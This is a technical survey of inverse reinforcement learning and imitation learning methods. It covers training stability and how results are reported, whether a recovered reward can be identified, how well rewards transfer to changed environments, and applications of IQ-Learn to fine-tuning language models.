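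Whether SQIL beat GAIL on the Atari game Breakout depended on which version of GAIL it was compared with. Reddy and colleagues tested SQIL on three Atari games against the original GAIL and a corrected version that learns a reward for the end of an episode. SQIL beat the corrected version on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The original version did about as well as SQIL on Space Invaders and better on Breakout. Its always-positive reward favours survival, which happens to be the right goal in those two games. Reddy and colleagues were right to use the corrected version in their main comparison.

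Arulkumaran and Lillrank have better evidence for recommending non-adversarial methods, because they tuned every algorithm in the same way. But they made the recommendation in 2021, so they couldn't consider HyPE or the later repairs to AIRL.

Another weakness of nearly all these tests is that the "expert" is a trained program. Orsini and colleagues concluded that such demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods developed only on them may perform badly on human demonstrations. The 2025 benchmark includes one robot task with human demonstrations, in which a simulated hand turns a pen. With ten trajectories, behavioural cloning scored 44, GAIL −9, f-IRL −65, AIRL −594 and IQ-Learn −752. Only PIRO beat cloning, scoring 254, while the expert scored 1,063. The ranking on this single task is very different from the one for walking robots.

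### How reporting can hide instability

Unstable training can produce high scores if a paper reports only the best part of a run. On two simulated robots, Reddy and colleagues scored SQIL by its best ten consecutive training episodes. They took the scores for behavioural cloning and GAIL from OpenAI's earlier published results, so the scores didn't come from matched runs. Their Car Racing scores come from 100 episodes played after training, so they don't reflect only the best part of a run.

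Choosing the best stretch can raise a score a lot. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success in each of 2,000 episodes. If we divide the run into blocks of 100, the best block will have a success rate of about 59% on average. With blocks of ten, the best will have about 90%. The measure favours unstable methods because they gain even more from this choice.

The main comparison in *RIZE* has a similar problem because it includes only the best quarter of episode returns. An agent that scores 5,000 in a quarter of its episodes and 500 in the rest would appear to score 5,000, although its average is 1,625. The shaded bands around the curves also cover only half a standard deviation, which makes the runs look more alike than they are.

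Ni and colleagues reported their results better, averaging over the last 10% of training and publishing standard deviations. The PIRO paper's table of returns gives averages but no measure of spread, and the paper bases its claims about stability on learning curves without quantifying how much the curves fluctuate.

The number of runs matters too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues, who trained leading reinforcement learning algorithms several times, changing only the random seed. The learning curves of a single algorithm could differ so much that they didn't overlap. The survey also cites work by Agarwal and colleagues on a set of Atari tasks, where comparing average scores from five runs per task suggested an improvement more than half the time even when there was none.

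The comparisons of f-IRL, IQ-Learn and PIRO used three or five runs, and so few runs are especially likely to miss occasional failures. If training fails in one run out of four, three runs will all succeed 42% of the time, and five will all succeed 24% of the time. It takes 11 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It measures typical performance more reliably, but it can hide the failures that a stability test should find. If six of eight runs score 5,000 and two score zero, the interquartile mean is 5,000, while the ordinary mean is 3,750.

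### What a fair stability test would measure

A stability test should measure how often training fails and how far performance falls after its peak. It would need at least 11 runs per method and task, and it should report typical performance, the share of failed runs and the average performance of the worst quarter of runs. Training should continue well past the point where scores level off. In an earlier test, the performance of SQIL, GAIL and AIRL dropped when they were retrained for twice the usual time, which a shorter run could have missed.

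Stability also depends on how sensitive a method is to its hyperparameters. The test should give each method the same number of tuning trials, then run it with settings slightly above and below the best ones, and on a new task with the best settings unchanged. The rule for when to stop training shouldn't use the true reward, because it isn't available in practice when learning from demonstrations.

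A test of whether the adversary causes the instability must change only the adversary. Reddy and colleagues came close to this in their image-based tests, where SQIL and GAIL both used deep Q-learning but gave the agent different rewards. SQIL did much better, but this may be because discriminators are hard to train on images.

The most informative experiment for comparing f-IRL and AIRL would swap their training schedules. AIRL would train its policy for ten episodes before each discriminator step, and f-IRL would update its reward as often as its policy. Both would use the same policy optimiser and handle episode endings the same way. If AIRL then became stable and f-IRL didn't, the balance between policy and reward updates would matter more than whether the method has an adversary.

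## Is the recovered reward the expert's reward?

Returns measure how well a learned policy performs, but they provide little information about the learned reward. A policy can match the expert perfectly even if the learned reward differs from the expert's, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Recovering the expert's reward requires assumptions in addition to the demonstrations.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

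Take any soft Q-function and add a number c(s) that depends only on the state. All the Q-values in a state rise by the same amount, so the policy exp(Q − V) stays the same. But V(s) also rises by c(s), so the implied reward Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] changes by

c(s) − γE[c(s')]

This is reward shaping with Φ = −c. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving the converse, that two rewards must differ by a term of this form if they give the same maximum entropy policy in the same environment with the same discount factor. Behaviour therefore determines the reward only up to one unknown number per state.

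Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or move to the other state at each step. The expert's true reward is 1 for every step that starts in B and 0 for every step that starts in A. At γ = 0.9, the maximum entropy policy chooses B as the next state with probability 0.71 from either state. All four rewards in the table produce this policy.

| Reward | Stay in A | A to B | Stay in B | B to A | Correlation with true reward |
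|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shifted, with c(A) = 0 and c(B) = −10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | −0.71 |
| Log-probability of the action | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 0 |
| Smallest average square on expert data | −0.67 | −0.17 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.67 |

(The correlations give the four state-action pairs equal weight.)

The expert likes being in B under the true reward, whereas under the shifted reward it likes arriving in B and dislikes leaving. We can't tell which motive the expert has from any recording of its choices in this environment.

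The reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s) is defined for any expert whose policy π gives every action a nonzero probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this reward satisfies the soft Bellman equation with V(s) = 0 everywhere. Behavioural cloning, which estimates π, therefore already supplies a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

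The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. The same paper proves that one policy is better than another by the same amount under all these rewards, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The choice of reward matters if the environment changes, or if someone wants to use the reward to learn what the expert values.

### What IQ-Learn's penalty selects

Without a penalty, IQ-Learn's objective equals the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which depends only on the policy. Kang shows that adding c(s) to Q doesn't change this objective, so the objective has the same value for all four rewards in the table.

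The squared penalty breaks this tie. As the penalty weakens toward zero, the solution approaches the reward with the smallest average square on the expert's data among those that reproduce the expert. In the example, this is the reward in the last row of the table, if the expert's starting states have the same distribution as its later ones. That reward assigns different values to staying in B and leaving B, although the true reward is the same for both.

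Nothing in the demonstrations suggests that the expert's reward is the one with the smallest square. Kang therefore describes the penalty as a preference among rewards, not a way to identify the true one. More data would only give a more precise estimate of the last row. Garg and colleagues proved that the penalised problem has a unique solution, but that solution need not be the true reward.

### Using an action whose reward is known

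Economists usually settle the matter by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state. In a classic model of when to replace bus engines, for example, the known action is replacing the engine. If k is the known action, the reward follows in three steps:

1. Estimate the expert's action probabilities π(a|s).
2. Solve V(s) = r(s,k) − log π(k|s) + γE[V(s')] for V, where s' is the state that follows action k. Everything else in the equation is known, and it has a single solution.
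3. Compute Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s), and then r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')].

In the two-state example, suppose we know that the reward for staying is 0 in A and 1 in B. The expert stays in A with probability 0.29 and in B with probability 0.71. Step 2 gives V(A) = (0 − log 0.29)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 12.4 and V(B) = (1 − log 0.71)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 13.4. Step 3 then gives a reward of 0 for moving from A to B and 1 for moving from B to A, which are the true rewards.

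If we wrongly assume that staying has zero reward in both states, V(B) comes out as 3.4 and we get the shifted reward from the table. An error of 1 in the known reward causes errors of 9 and 10 elsewhere. We can't detect the mistake from the expert's behaviour, because both rewards fit it perfectly.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* turns this idea into a practical method called GenPQR. It also allows a more general normalisation, in which a weighted average of the rewards in each state must equal a known value:

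Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

Putting all the weight μ on one action gives the known-action rule. Equal weights with g = 0 assume instead that the rewards in each state average zero. GenPQR has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, and let u(s,a) be the log of its probabilities.
2. Find the Q-function of the policy μ for the reward u − g. This Q satisfies Q(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γE[Q(s',a')], where μ chooses a'. One can solve the equation by repeated regression, each time fitting a new Q to the right-hand side computed with the old one.
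3. Set r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_a' μ(a'|s) Q(s,a') + g(s).

GenPQR needs only recorded transitions and has no adversary, but it relies on several assumptions:

- The expert follows the maximum entropy model with a known weight on entropy. If the weight is unknown, behaviour determines the reward only up to scale.
- The discount factor and the normalisation are correct.
- The expert takes every action with some probability in every state. The error bound grows as 1/√p, where p is the smallest action probability, so an action that is 100 times rarer makes part of the bound ten times larger.
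- The data covers the states that the policy μ would visit.

An expert that almost always takes the same action in a given state, as many trained programs do, strains the third assumption.

The paper tests GenPQR in an artificial environment with five actions, one of which always has a reward of zero. With 1,000 trajectories, the reward from AIRL's state-only network had a correlation of −0.01 with the true reward. When GenPQR computed a reward from AIRL's learned policy, the correlation was 0.72. When it started from a behavioural clone instead, the correlation was 0.81 and the process took less than a fifth of the time.

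This test puts AIRL at a disadvantage because no state-only reward can match the true one. If one action always has a reward of zero, a state-only reward must be zero everywhere to be correct, but the true reward is not zero everywhere. The result still shows that a policy can contain information about the expert's reward that is missing from the reward network trained alongside it.

A second source of data can also provide the normalisation. In a version with 20 actions, the researchers added trajectories that recorded states and outcomes but not actions, and used them to estimate the average reward in each state. With 5,000 of these trajectories, the correlation rose to 0.89, from 0.79 with the known action alone.

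*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) treats the precision of the inferred reward as the main measure of success and replaces the separate steps with one loss. In Kang's presentation, the loss for a transition is

−log π(a|s) + 1[a = k] (r(s,k) + γV(s') − Q(s,k))²

where 1[a = k] is 1 for the known action and 0 for the others. The loss of offline IQ-Learn has the same first part, since V − Q = −log π, but a different square. IQ-Learn pulls the implied reward of every demonstrated action towards zero, while the newer loss pulls the implied reward of one action towards its known value.

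If the environment is random, the newer loss also needs a correction for noise in the observed next state. The method removes this noise using a second function trained to predict V(s'). This formally makes the problem minimax again, but training the second function is just an ordinary regression.

### f-IRL's claim about state-only rewards

Restricting the form of the reward also narrows the choice. In the table, only the true reward gives both actions in a state the same value. Knowing that the reward depends only on the state therefore rules out the other three and leaves only a constant undetermined.

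Ni and colleagues claim that f-IRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant in this way, and they refer to AIRL's theorem for the proof. Kang's analysis of that theorem shows that it needs all of the following conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state. The standard rewards for Hopper and Half-Cheetah fail this test slightly, because they subtract a cost for large actions.
- The learned reward reproduces the expert's policy exactly. With few demonstrations or incomplete training, it does so only approximately.
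- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and chains of such links must connect all the states.

The last condition can fail in simple environments. For example, an agent might move one square up, down, left or right on a chessboard at every step. It alternates between white and black squares whatever it does, so a bonus for white squares doesn't affect its choices, and no one can tell from its behaviour whether the bonus exists.

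Ni and colleagues' version of the theorem requires linked states but doesn't mention deterministic dynamics. Without that condition, the theorem can fail. Suppose there are three states, x, y and z, and in every state one action leads to y while the other leads to x or z with equal probability. Adding 0 to the reward of x, 1 to that of y and 2 to that of z raises the expected reward on the next step by 1 for both actions, so the expert's behaviour doesn't change. All three states are linked, and the original and modified rewards depend only on the state, yet they differ by more than a constant.

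The condition on the policy is also a problem because f-IRL matches only state frequencies. Matching them is enough if the expert follows a maximum entropy policy for a state-only reward, because expert and learner then both follow the most random policy with those state frequencies, and there is only one. The expert who always moves clockwise around a circle doesn't follow a maximum entropy policy for a state-only reward, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

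The undetermined constant is harmless unless episodes can end early, when it affects how much the agent values survival.

### What IQ-Learn's reward correlations measure

Garg and colleagues measured the correlation between IQ-Learn's rewards and the true rewards on five tasks. It was 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 on Lunar Lander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. A correlation of 0.67 means that a linear function of the learned reward explains about 45% of the variation in the true reward. On Hopper they also tested GAIL, which scored 0.90, and SQIL, which scored 0.72.

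Garg and colleagues concluded from the Hopper result that the learned reward is almost linear in the true reward and suitable for IRL. But the Hopper figure compares the total reward of whole episodes, and there are two reasons to think this is a weak test. Both are inferences from the published numbers and formulas, since they didn't test either one.

One reason is that totals hide this ambiguity. Along a trajectory, the discounted sum of c(s) − γc(s') is c(s₀), so for episodes with the same starting state, every reward that explains the expert gives the same totals up to a constant. In the two-state example, the shifted reward correlates at −0.71 with the true reward step by step, but its discounted totals over long runs would correlate at 1. If the totals are undiscounted, the cancellation is only approximate, and at γ = 0.99 about 1% of each c(s) remains.

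The other reason is that totals depend on episode length. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays up. Suppose three episodes last 200, 500 and 1,000 steps and have true returns of 500, 1,600 and 3,500. A reward of 1 per step contains no information about how to hop, but its totals would correlate with these returns at over 0.99.

GAIL's score fits this explanation. As imitation succeeds, GAIL's reward approaches the same positive constant everywhere, and Ni and colleagues list GAIL among the methods that don't recover a reward. If such a method scores 0.90, a high score is little evidence of a usable reward. The test still separates the methods somewhat, since IQ-Learn scored higher than GAIL and SQIL scored lower.

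The result on Half-Cheetah is more informative because its episodes always run to full length, so survival can't explain the correlation of 0.86. However, the table doesn't show whether this figure compares steps or episodes, and it has no scores for GAIL or SQIL on this task.

Garg and colleagues also found that IQ-Learn's rewards on a small grid were very similar to those of classical maximum entropy IRL, which took more than three times as long. This is good evidence that the two methods solve the same problem, but weaker evidence that IQ-Learn recovers the true reward, because maximum entropy IRL has the same ambiguity. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics.

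A more demanding test would normalise the learned and true rewards in the same way, for instance by shifting both so that one chosen action has zero reward in every state. It would then compare them step by step, including in states the expert rarely visits.

### When the expert doesn't follow the model

All these results assume that the expert follows the maximum entropy model. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate write that the standard models of behaviour in IRL are known to be wrong in most applications, but that there has been little research on the consequences. They try to find exactly which kinds of error each model is robust to. Their later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), covers both this problem and the ambiguity of the reward.

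Suppose an expert takes the better of two actions 90% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. The better action then has a probability of 95% in every state. Under the maximum entropy model, this means its Q-value is always higher by log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, however much the choice matters. Knowing the reward of one action can't correct this, because the error is in the differences between Q-values, which the method takes directly from the action probabilities.

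Assuming the wrong discount factor also distorts the recovered reward. In the two-state example, the true γ is 0.9 and a step in B is worth 1 more than a step in A. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state, but assumes γ = 0.5, would conclude that the difference is 1.8.

The expert's choices alone often can't reveal such errors, because the log-probability reward fits any policy that gives every action some probability. Restricting the reward can make the model of behaviour testable, since a state-only reward, for example, can't explain every policy. Skalse and Abate describe how other researchers have tried to make the model more accurate, either by adding detail by hand or by learning it from data.

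In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several imperfect demonstrators and assume an upper limit on how far each one's return falls short of the best possible. They then keep every reward consistent with all the limits, without using a probabilistic model.

For example, in a one-step task with two actions, let the rewards be non-negative and add up to 1. One demonstrator chooses the first action 80% of the time and loses at most 0.1 on average compared with always choosing the better action. The first action's reward must then be between about 0.44 and 0.75. If it were above 0.75, choosing the other action 20% of the time would lose more than 0.1 on average. A second demonstrator, who chooses the first action 95% of the time and loses at most 0.02 on average, narrows the range to between about 0.49 and 0.70.

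Kim and colleagues prove that when demonstrators are imperfect, maximum entropy methods can do much worse than the set-based method, even when given each demonstrator's reliability. For some datasets, the set-based method's error bound is arbitrarily small, while the maximum entropy reward still scores the policy that is optimal under the true reward below another policy by a fixed amount. One reason is that maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes.

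The set-based method requires someone to supply the limits, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. The set also always contains a constant reward, since every policy is optimal under it, so choosing a useful reward requires another criterion.

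## Can the recovered reward train a new policy or survive a change of environment?

A recovered reward is useful if it can train policies other than the one learned alongside it. The easier test is to freeze the reward and train a new policy in the same environment. The harder test is to change the dynamics before training, and the ambiguity of the reward matters only in this case.

### Training a fresh policy from a frozen reward

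GAIL's reward cannot train a new policy even in the original environment, because it is the same everywhere once imitation succeeds. Rewards from other methods can fail here too, because a new policy starts out in poor states that the reward network may not have been updated on since early in training, and the reward has to guide the policy away from them.

Ni and colleagues ran this test in 2020 with rewards learned from one expert trajectory. They used soft actor-critic to train a new policy on each frozen reward, then measured the policy's return under the true reward. The table shows returns as a share of the expert's, and f-IRL's figures are averages over its three divergences. The "original" policy is the one trained alongside the reward.

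| Method and policy | Hopper | Walker | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL, original | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, retrained | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL, original | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL, retrained | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

Both methods passed, with similar scores. The retrained policies did about as well as the original ones or better, and the gain was largest on Ant. The rewards there may already have been good enough, while the policies trained alongside them hadn't finished learning. But the original Ant runs varied a lot, and Ni and colleagues don't report the spread for the retrained policies, so the gain could also come from one fewer failed run.

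AIRL's reward was tested only on Half-Cheetah, where AIRL's original policy had reached 0.19 of the expert's return. A new policy trained on that reward scored −0.03.

Retraining also has to use the same entropy weight that was used to learn the reward. In the example with one state and two actions, the expert chooses the first action 90% of the time. With an entropy weight of 0.01, IQ-Learn's rewards for the two actions differ by only about 0.022, which is enough to reproduce the expert almost exactly. A new agent trained on the same reward with an entropy weight of 0.2 would choose the first action only 53% of the time.

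### A learned reward as an exploration aid

Ni and colleagues also used a learned reward to help with a different task in the same environment. A point starts in one corner of a square room six units wide and has 30 steps to reach a tiny region in the opposite corner, where the reward is 1. The other two corners give a reward of 0.1 each. Soft actor-critic on its own always learned to go to one of these two corners instead.

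As a prior, they took the reward that f-IRL had learned for a uniform density over the room, which rises with distance from the start. They added it to the task's reward as a shaping term:

r(s,a,s') = r_task(s,a,s') + λ[γ r_prior(s') − r_prior(s)]

A step away from the start earns a bonus, which the agent loses if it steps back. The opposite corner is about 8.5 units from the start and the other two corners are 6 units away, so the bonus keeps growing beyond the distractions. With f-IRL's reward, the agent did well over a wider range of λ and entropy weights than with rewards from the discriminators of GAIL and f-MAX. Maximum entropy IRL learned a reward similar to f-IRL's.

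Because the prior enters as shaping, a poor prior can slow learning but can't make a wrong goal optimal. In a 30-step episode, this holds only if the bonus for the last state cancels too. The task also suited the method, because the goal was in the farthest corner. A bonus for distance would do little to help find a goal near the start.

### When two actions swap their effects

Suppose that from one state, going left leads to a goal worth 1 and going right leads to a trap worth 0. A maximum entropy expert goes left 73% of the time. This behavior is consistent with a reward of 1 for the action "left" and 0 for "right", but also with a reward of 1 for being at the goal and 0 for being in the trap.

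If the effects of the two actions are swapped, an agent trained on the action reward still chooses left 73% of the time, which now leads to the trap, while an agent trained on the state reward chooses right 73% of the time and reaches the goal.

AIRL's state-action form learns the first kind of reward, so it also leads to the trap 73% of the time. AIRL's state-only form is meant to avoid this, but *Hybrid-AIRL* points out that this form needs the actual next state. The next state is often unavailable when the learner has only recorded data or sees only part of the state.

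If the expert went left because left took less effort, the action reward would be correct and the state reward would mislead the new agent. We can't tell from the original demonstrations which reward is correct, so a state-only reward transfers only if the expert's true reward depended only on the state.

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* argues that explicit rewards withstand changes of dynamics better than implicit ones, because a Q-function mixes the reward with the environment. This advantage is real but not sufficient, since a reward of 1 for "left" will still fail after the swap even if it is stored in its own network.

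### What IQ-Learn and SQIL leave behind

Garg and colleagues say that IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the dynamics, "preventing trivial use on reward transfer settings". The problem is severe if one computes the implied reward, Q(s,a) − γV(s'), with next states from the new environment and trains a fresh policy on the result. The new soft Q-function Q' and value V' must satisfy

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] + γE[V'(s')]

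The old Q-function solves this equation, and the solution is unique. Retraining therefore reproduces the old policy exactly, however much the environment has changed.

In the swapped example, suppose the agent receives the goal's reward one step after arriving, and ignore discounting. Then V is 1 at the goal and 0 in the trap, and Q is 1 for left and 0 for right. After the swap, the recovered reward is 1 − 0 = 1 for going left into the trap and 0 − 1 = −1 for going right to the goal. If we add the value of the state the agent reaches, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, the same as before the swap.

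To avoid this, one has to compute r(s,a) with next states from the old environment and then freeze it. Garg and colleagues suggest a similar step for future work, training a separate reward model from the finished Q-function. In the example, such a model could store a reward of 0 for both moves and 1 for the goal, and these rewards would remain valid after the swap.

However, a separate model can only copy the reward that IQ-Learn selects. In the earlier example, where the expert likes being in state B, the squared penalty selects a reward that treats staying and moving differently. If we freeze that reward and swap the effects of "stay" and "move", a new maximum entropy agent chooses B only about 48% of the time. It would still choose B 71% of the time under the true reward.

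IQ-Learn's state-only variant is meant to avoid this. Garg and colleagues plot the reward it learned for a moving point that has to get around a barrier to a target. The reward is high on all sides of the target, which suggests that it depends on position and not on the direction of movement. This is encouraging, but the plot doesn't show that a new policy can learn from the reward. Their robustness tests changed the starting positions and the goals, not the dynamics. The variant's reward also comes from the same formula, so one would still have to save it before leaving the original environment.

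SQIL leaves only its labels and a Q-function, and neither describes the task. Running SQIL again after the swap doesn't help in the one-step version of the example. Most of the demonstrated actions are still "left" with a label of 1, so the agent again learns to go left about 55% of the time, which now leads to the trap.

### The disabled ant

The best-known transfer test comes from the AIRL paper, and Ni and colleagues repeated it with f-IRL. The expert is a simulated four-legged ant that runs forward. In the new environment, two of the ant's legs are shrunk and disabled, so it needs a different gait. The table gives returns under the true reward in the new environment.

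| What is transferred | Return | Share of the true reward's score |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | −29.9 | Below zero |
| AIRL's reward | 130.3 | 41% |
| f-IRL's reward | 141.1 | 45% |
| Maximum entropy IRL's reward | 145.5 | 46% |
| The true reward | 315.5 | 100% |

Training a new policy on a recovered reward worked far better than reusing GAIL's policy. With f-IRL's reward, the ant learned to crawl forward, using the disabled legs as supports. But f-IRL scored only slightly higher than AIRL, slightly lower than maximum entropy IRL, and less than half as high as training on the true reward.

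f-IRL's small lead over AIRL means little, because Ni and colleagues copied the GAIL and AIRL figures from the AIRL paper. They ran AIRL themselves but couldn't match its published result. They also didn't know how many demonstrations the original test used, and their own paper gives 16 in one place and 32 in another.

An appendix reports a much higher score of 232.5 for f-IRL, or 74% of the true reward's score. This score comes from the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, while the figures for the other methods are unchanged. The result shows that f-IRL's reward can sometimes transfer well, but the comparison with the other methods isn't fair.

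Ni and colleagues' theorem guarantees a reward that works under any dynamics if certain conditions hold, so a score of 45% suggests that they didn't. One possible reason is that the state includes the ant's leg positions as well as its speed. A reward learned from a healthy ant may favour healthy postures, and the demonstrations didn't include the postures of a crawling ant. Maximum entropy IRL used the same kind of reward network and scored almost the same, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

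### Lunar Lander with wind

The 2025 PIRO paper tested transfer on Lunar Lander. PIRO learned a reward in still air, then used that reward to train a policy with random wind added. The paper shows example flights and describes the policy as generally robust, with some failures. PIRO also failed occasionally in still air.

This is weak evidence of transfer, since the paper gives no scores for the windy flights and doesn't compare the result with any other method. The most useful comparison would be with the old policy, flown in the wind without retraining. Wind disturbs the craft, but each engine still pushes in the same direction, so the old policy might have worked too.

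A separate PIRO experiment recovered a reward that depends only on the state. In a 7 × 7 grid where the true reward is minus the distance to a target, the learned reward closely resembled the true one. The dynamics didn't change in this test.

### Learning from several environments

After the swap, the action reward predicts that the expert will still go left 73% of the time, while the state reward predicts that the expert will now go right. A few demonstrations in the swapped environment would show which prediction is correct, which demonstrations from the original environment cannot do.

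In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates. The true reward is the same in all of them. The learner first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the one where the best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

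Their main experiment used random environments with 20 states and five actions. The researchers gave each method 100 expert trajectories, from either one environment or a set of ten, then tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table shows how far each method fell short of the best possible policy in the worst of these environments, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In "evenly different" sets, rewards transfer poorly between every pair of environments. In "mixed" sets, some pairs are much more alike than others. RIME is an earlier method that trains one policy to imitate experts in several environments.

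| Method | Training data | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | One environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| IRL | One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning | One environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| RIME | Several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| IRL | Ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL | Environments chosen by the learner | 2.9 | 12.6 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's actions. This may be because a new policy optimises the arbitrary parts of the reward along with the correct ones, while a clone just repeats what the expert did. With demonstrations from ten environments, the same IRL objective cut the shortfall from 18.2 to 3.2 in the evenly different sets. The variety of the data therefore mattered much more than the choice between IRL and cloning. Letting the learner choose helped most in the mixed sets. (The last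 row is the version without the initial round, which did slightly better than the full method.)

Villin and colleagues also prove a bound on the shortfall in a new environment. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations can't reduce the other part, which comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the training environments.

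In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with the same three goals. Without the initial round, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, a maximum entropy expert moves at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than another.

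These results don't rank the methods in this report, because the experiments didn't include AIRL, SQIL, IQ-Learn or f-IRL. The learned rewards could depend on actions as well as states, so the poor result from one environment doesn't test state-only rewards. The theory assumes an expert who follows the maximum entropy model with a known entropy weight.

*ConTraIRL* (2026) tests transfer on larger problems, using four simulated robots (Ant, Half-Cheetah, Walker and Swimmer) and varying each robot's dynamics and goal separately. The learner is given full expert trajectories for some combinations of dynamics and goal, and must produce a reward for the others from only a few expert states. The experiment then trains a policy on that reward and scores it with the true reward. A policy should score badly if its reward depends on the dynamics of the training robots, though the few expert states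 make the test easier than transfer to a completely unseen environment.

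## What happens when these methods are applied to language models and robots?

Outside simulated benchmarks, researchers have mostly built on IQ-Learn and related methods. Some of these applications use the recovered reward to train a policy, while in others it is only a by-product.

### Text as a decision problem

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on example texts by behavioural cloning, which trains the model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). In Markov decision process terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added.

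IQ-Learn is simpler to apply to a language model than to a robot. The current state and the chosen token determine the next state, so squaring the implied reward causes no bias from random transitions. The number of possible tokens is finite, so V(s) is a sum that can be calculated exactly. The model already gives each token a score, called a logit, and samples tokens with probability proportional to exp(logit). This is the formula for a maximum entropy policy, so the logits can serve as Q-values without a new network.

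However, ordinary training fixes only the differences between logits, so IQ-Learn has to find their overall level during fine-tuning.

### Next-token prediction with a penalty

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn's loss so that ordinary next-token prediction appears as one of its terms. For a demonstrated token, the loss with the squared penalty is

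−(r − r²/4) + V(s) − γV(s')

where r is the implied reward. If entropy has a weight of λ, the soft Bellman equation gives

V(s) − γV(s') = r − λ log π(a|s)

Substituting this into the loss cancels the two terms in r and leaves

r²/4 − λ log π(a|s)

Now write v for V/λ, so that r = λ[v(s) + log π(a|s) − γv(s')]. Dividing the loss by λ, and dropping a factor of 1/4 that only rescales the penalty, gives

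−log π(a|s) + λ [v(s) + log π(a|s) − γv(s')]²

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second is a temporal-difference penalty, which compares the values of consecutive states. Together they are a reformulation of the offline IQ-Learn loss that lets a developer start from ordinary fine-tuning (λ = 0) and increase the penalty gradually.

Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers, and 90% of the demonstrations use the first. The text ends after the answer, so v(s') is zero. The penalty is zero only if v(s) equals −log π for both answers, which requires them to be equally likely. With λ = 0.1, the best compromise gives the first answer a probability of about 87% instead of 90%. The penalty therefore makes outputs somewhat more varied, and because it includes the next state's value, it can do this across whole texts.

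### Quality, diversity and cost

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The tasks were school math problems (GSM8k), summarization (XSUM and TLDR) and English-to-German translation (WMT22). These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current ones.

On T5, IQ-Learn performed slightly better on tasks than likelihood training, most clearly in mathematics, and gave more varied outputs. Adding an entropy bonus to likelihood training also increased variety, but hurt performance much more. With PaLM 2, IQ-Learn's advantage was clearest at low sampling temperatures, where the model mostly picks its most likely tokens.

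The translation results suggest that λ doesn't need careful tuning. Likelihood training scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. IQ-Learn scored between 33.7 and 35.7 for every λ tested from 0.05 to 1. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, likelihood training overfitted and got worse over time, while IQ-Learn didn't.

The offline version also adds fairly little computation time. An update of the largest T5 model took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.03 for likelihood training. An online version, which also trains on the model's own outputs, needs another 1.82 seconds per batch to generate them. The online version made outputs more varied but hardly improved performance on GSM8k.

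Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried GAIL, which was harder to stabilise. With T5, GAIL had to start from a model already trained by maximum likelihood, and with PaLM 2 it was very difficult to train. A language model can end an episode at any point by choosing the end-of-text token, so the bias from always-positive rewards is easy to exploit. On XSUM, models trained with GAIL often wrote summaries of the maximum length until the researchers added a likelihood term to the loss.

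### Do the extracted rewards measure quality?

The researchers tested the rewards by adding up the implied reward over each generated text and comparing the totals with standard quality measures. The table gives rank correlations for online IQ-Learn and for a model trained only by likelihood.

| Task | Measure of quality | IQ-Learn | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Word overlap with a reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
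| WMT22 | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8k | Correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

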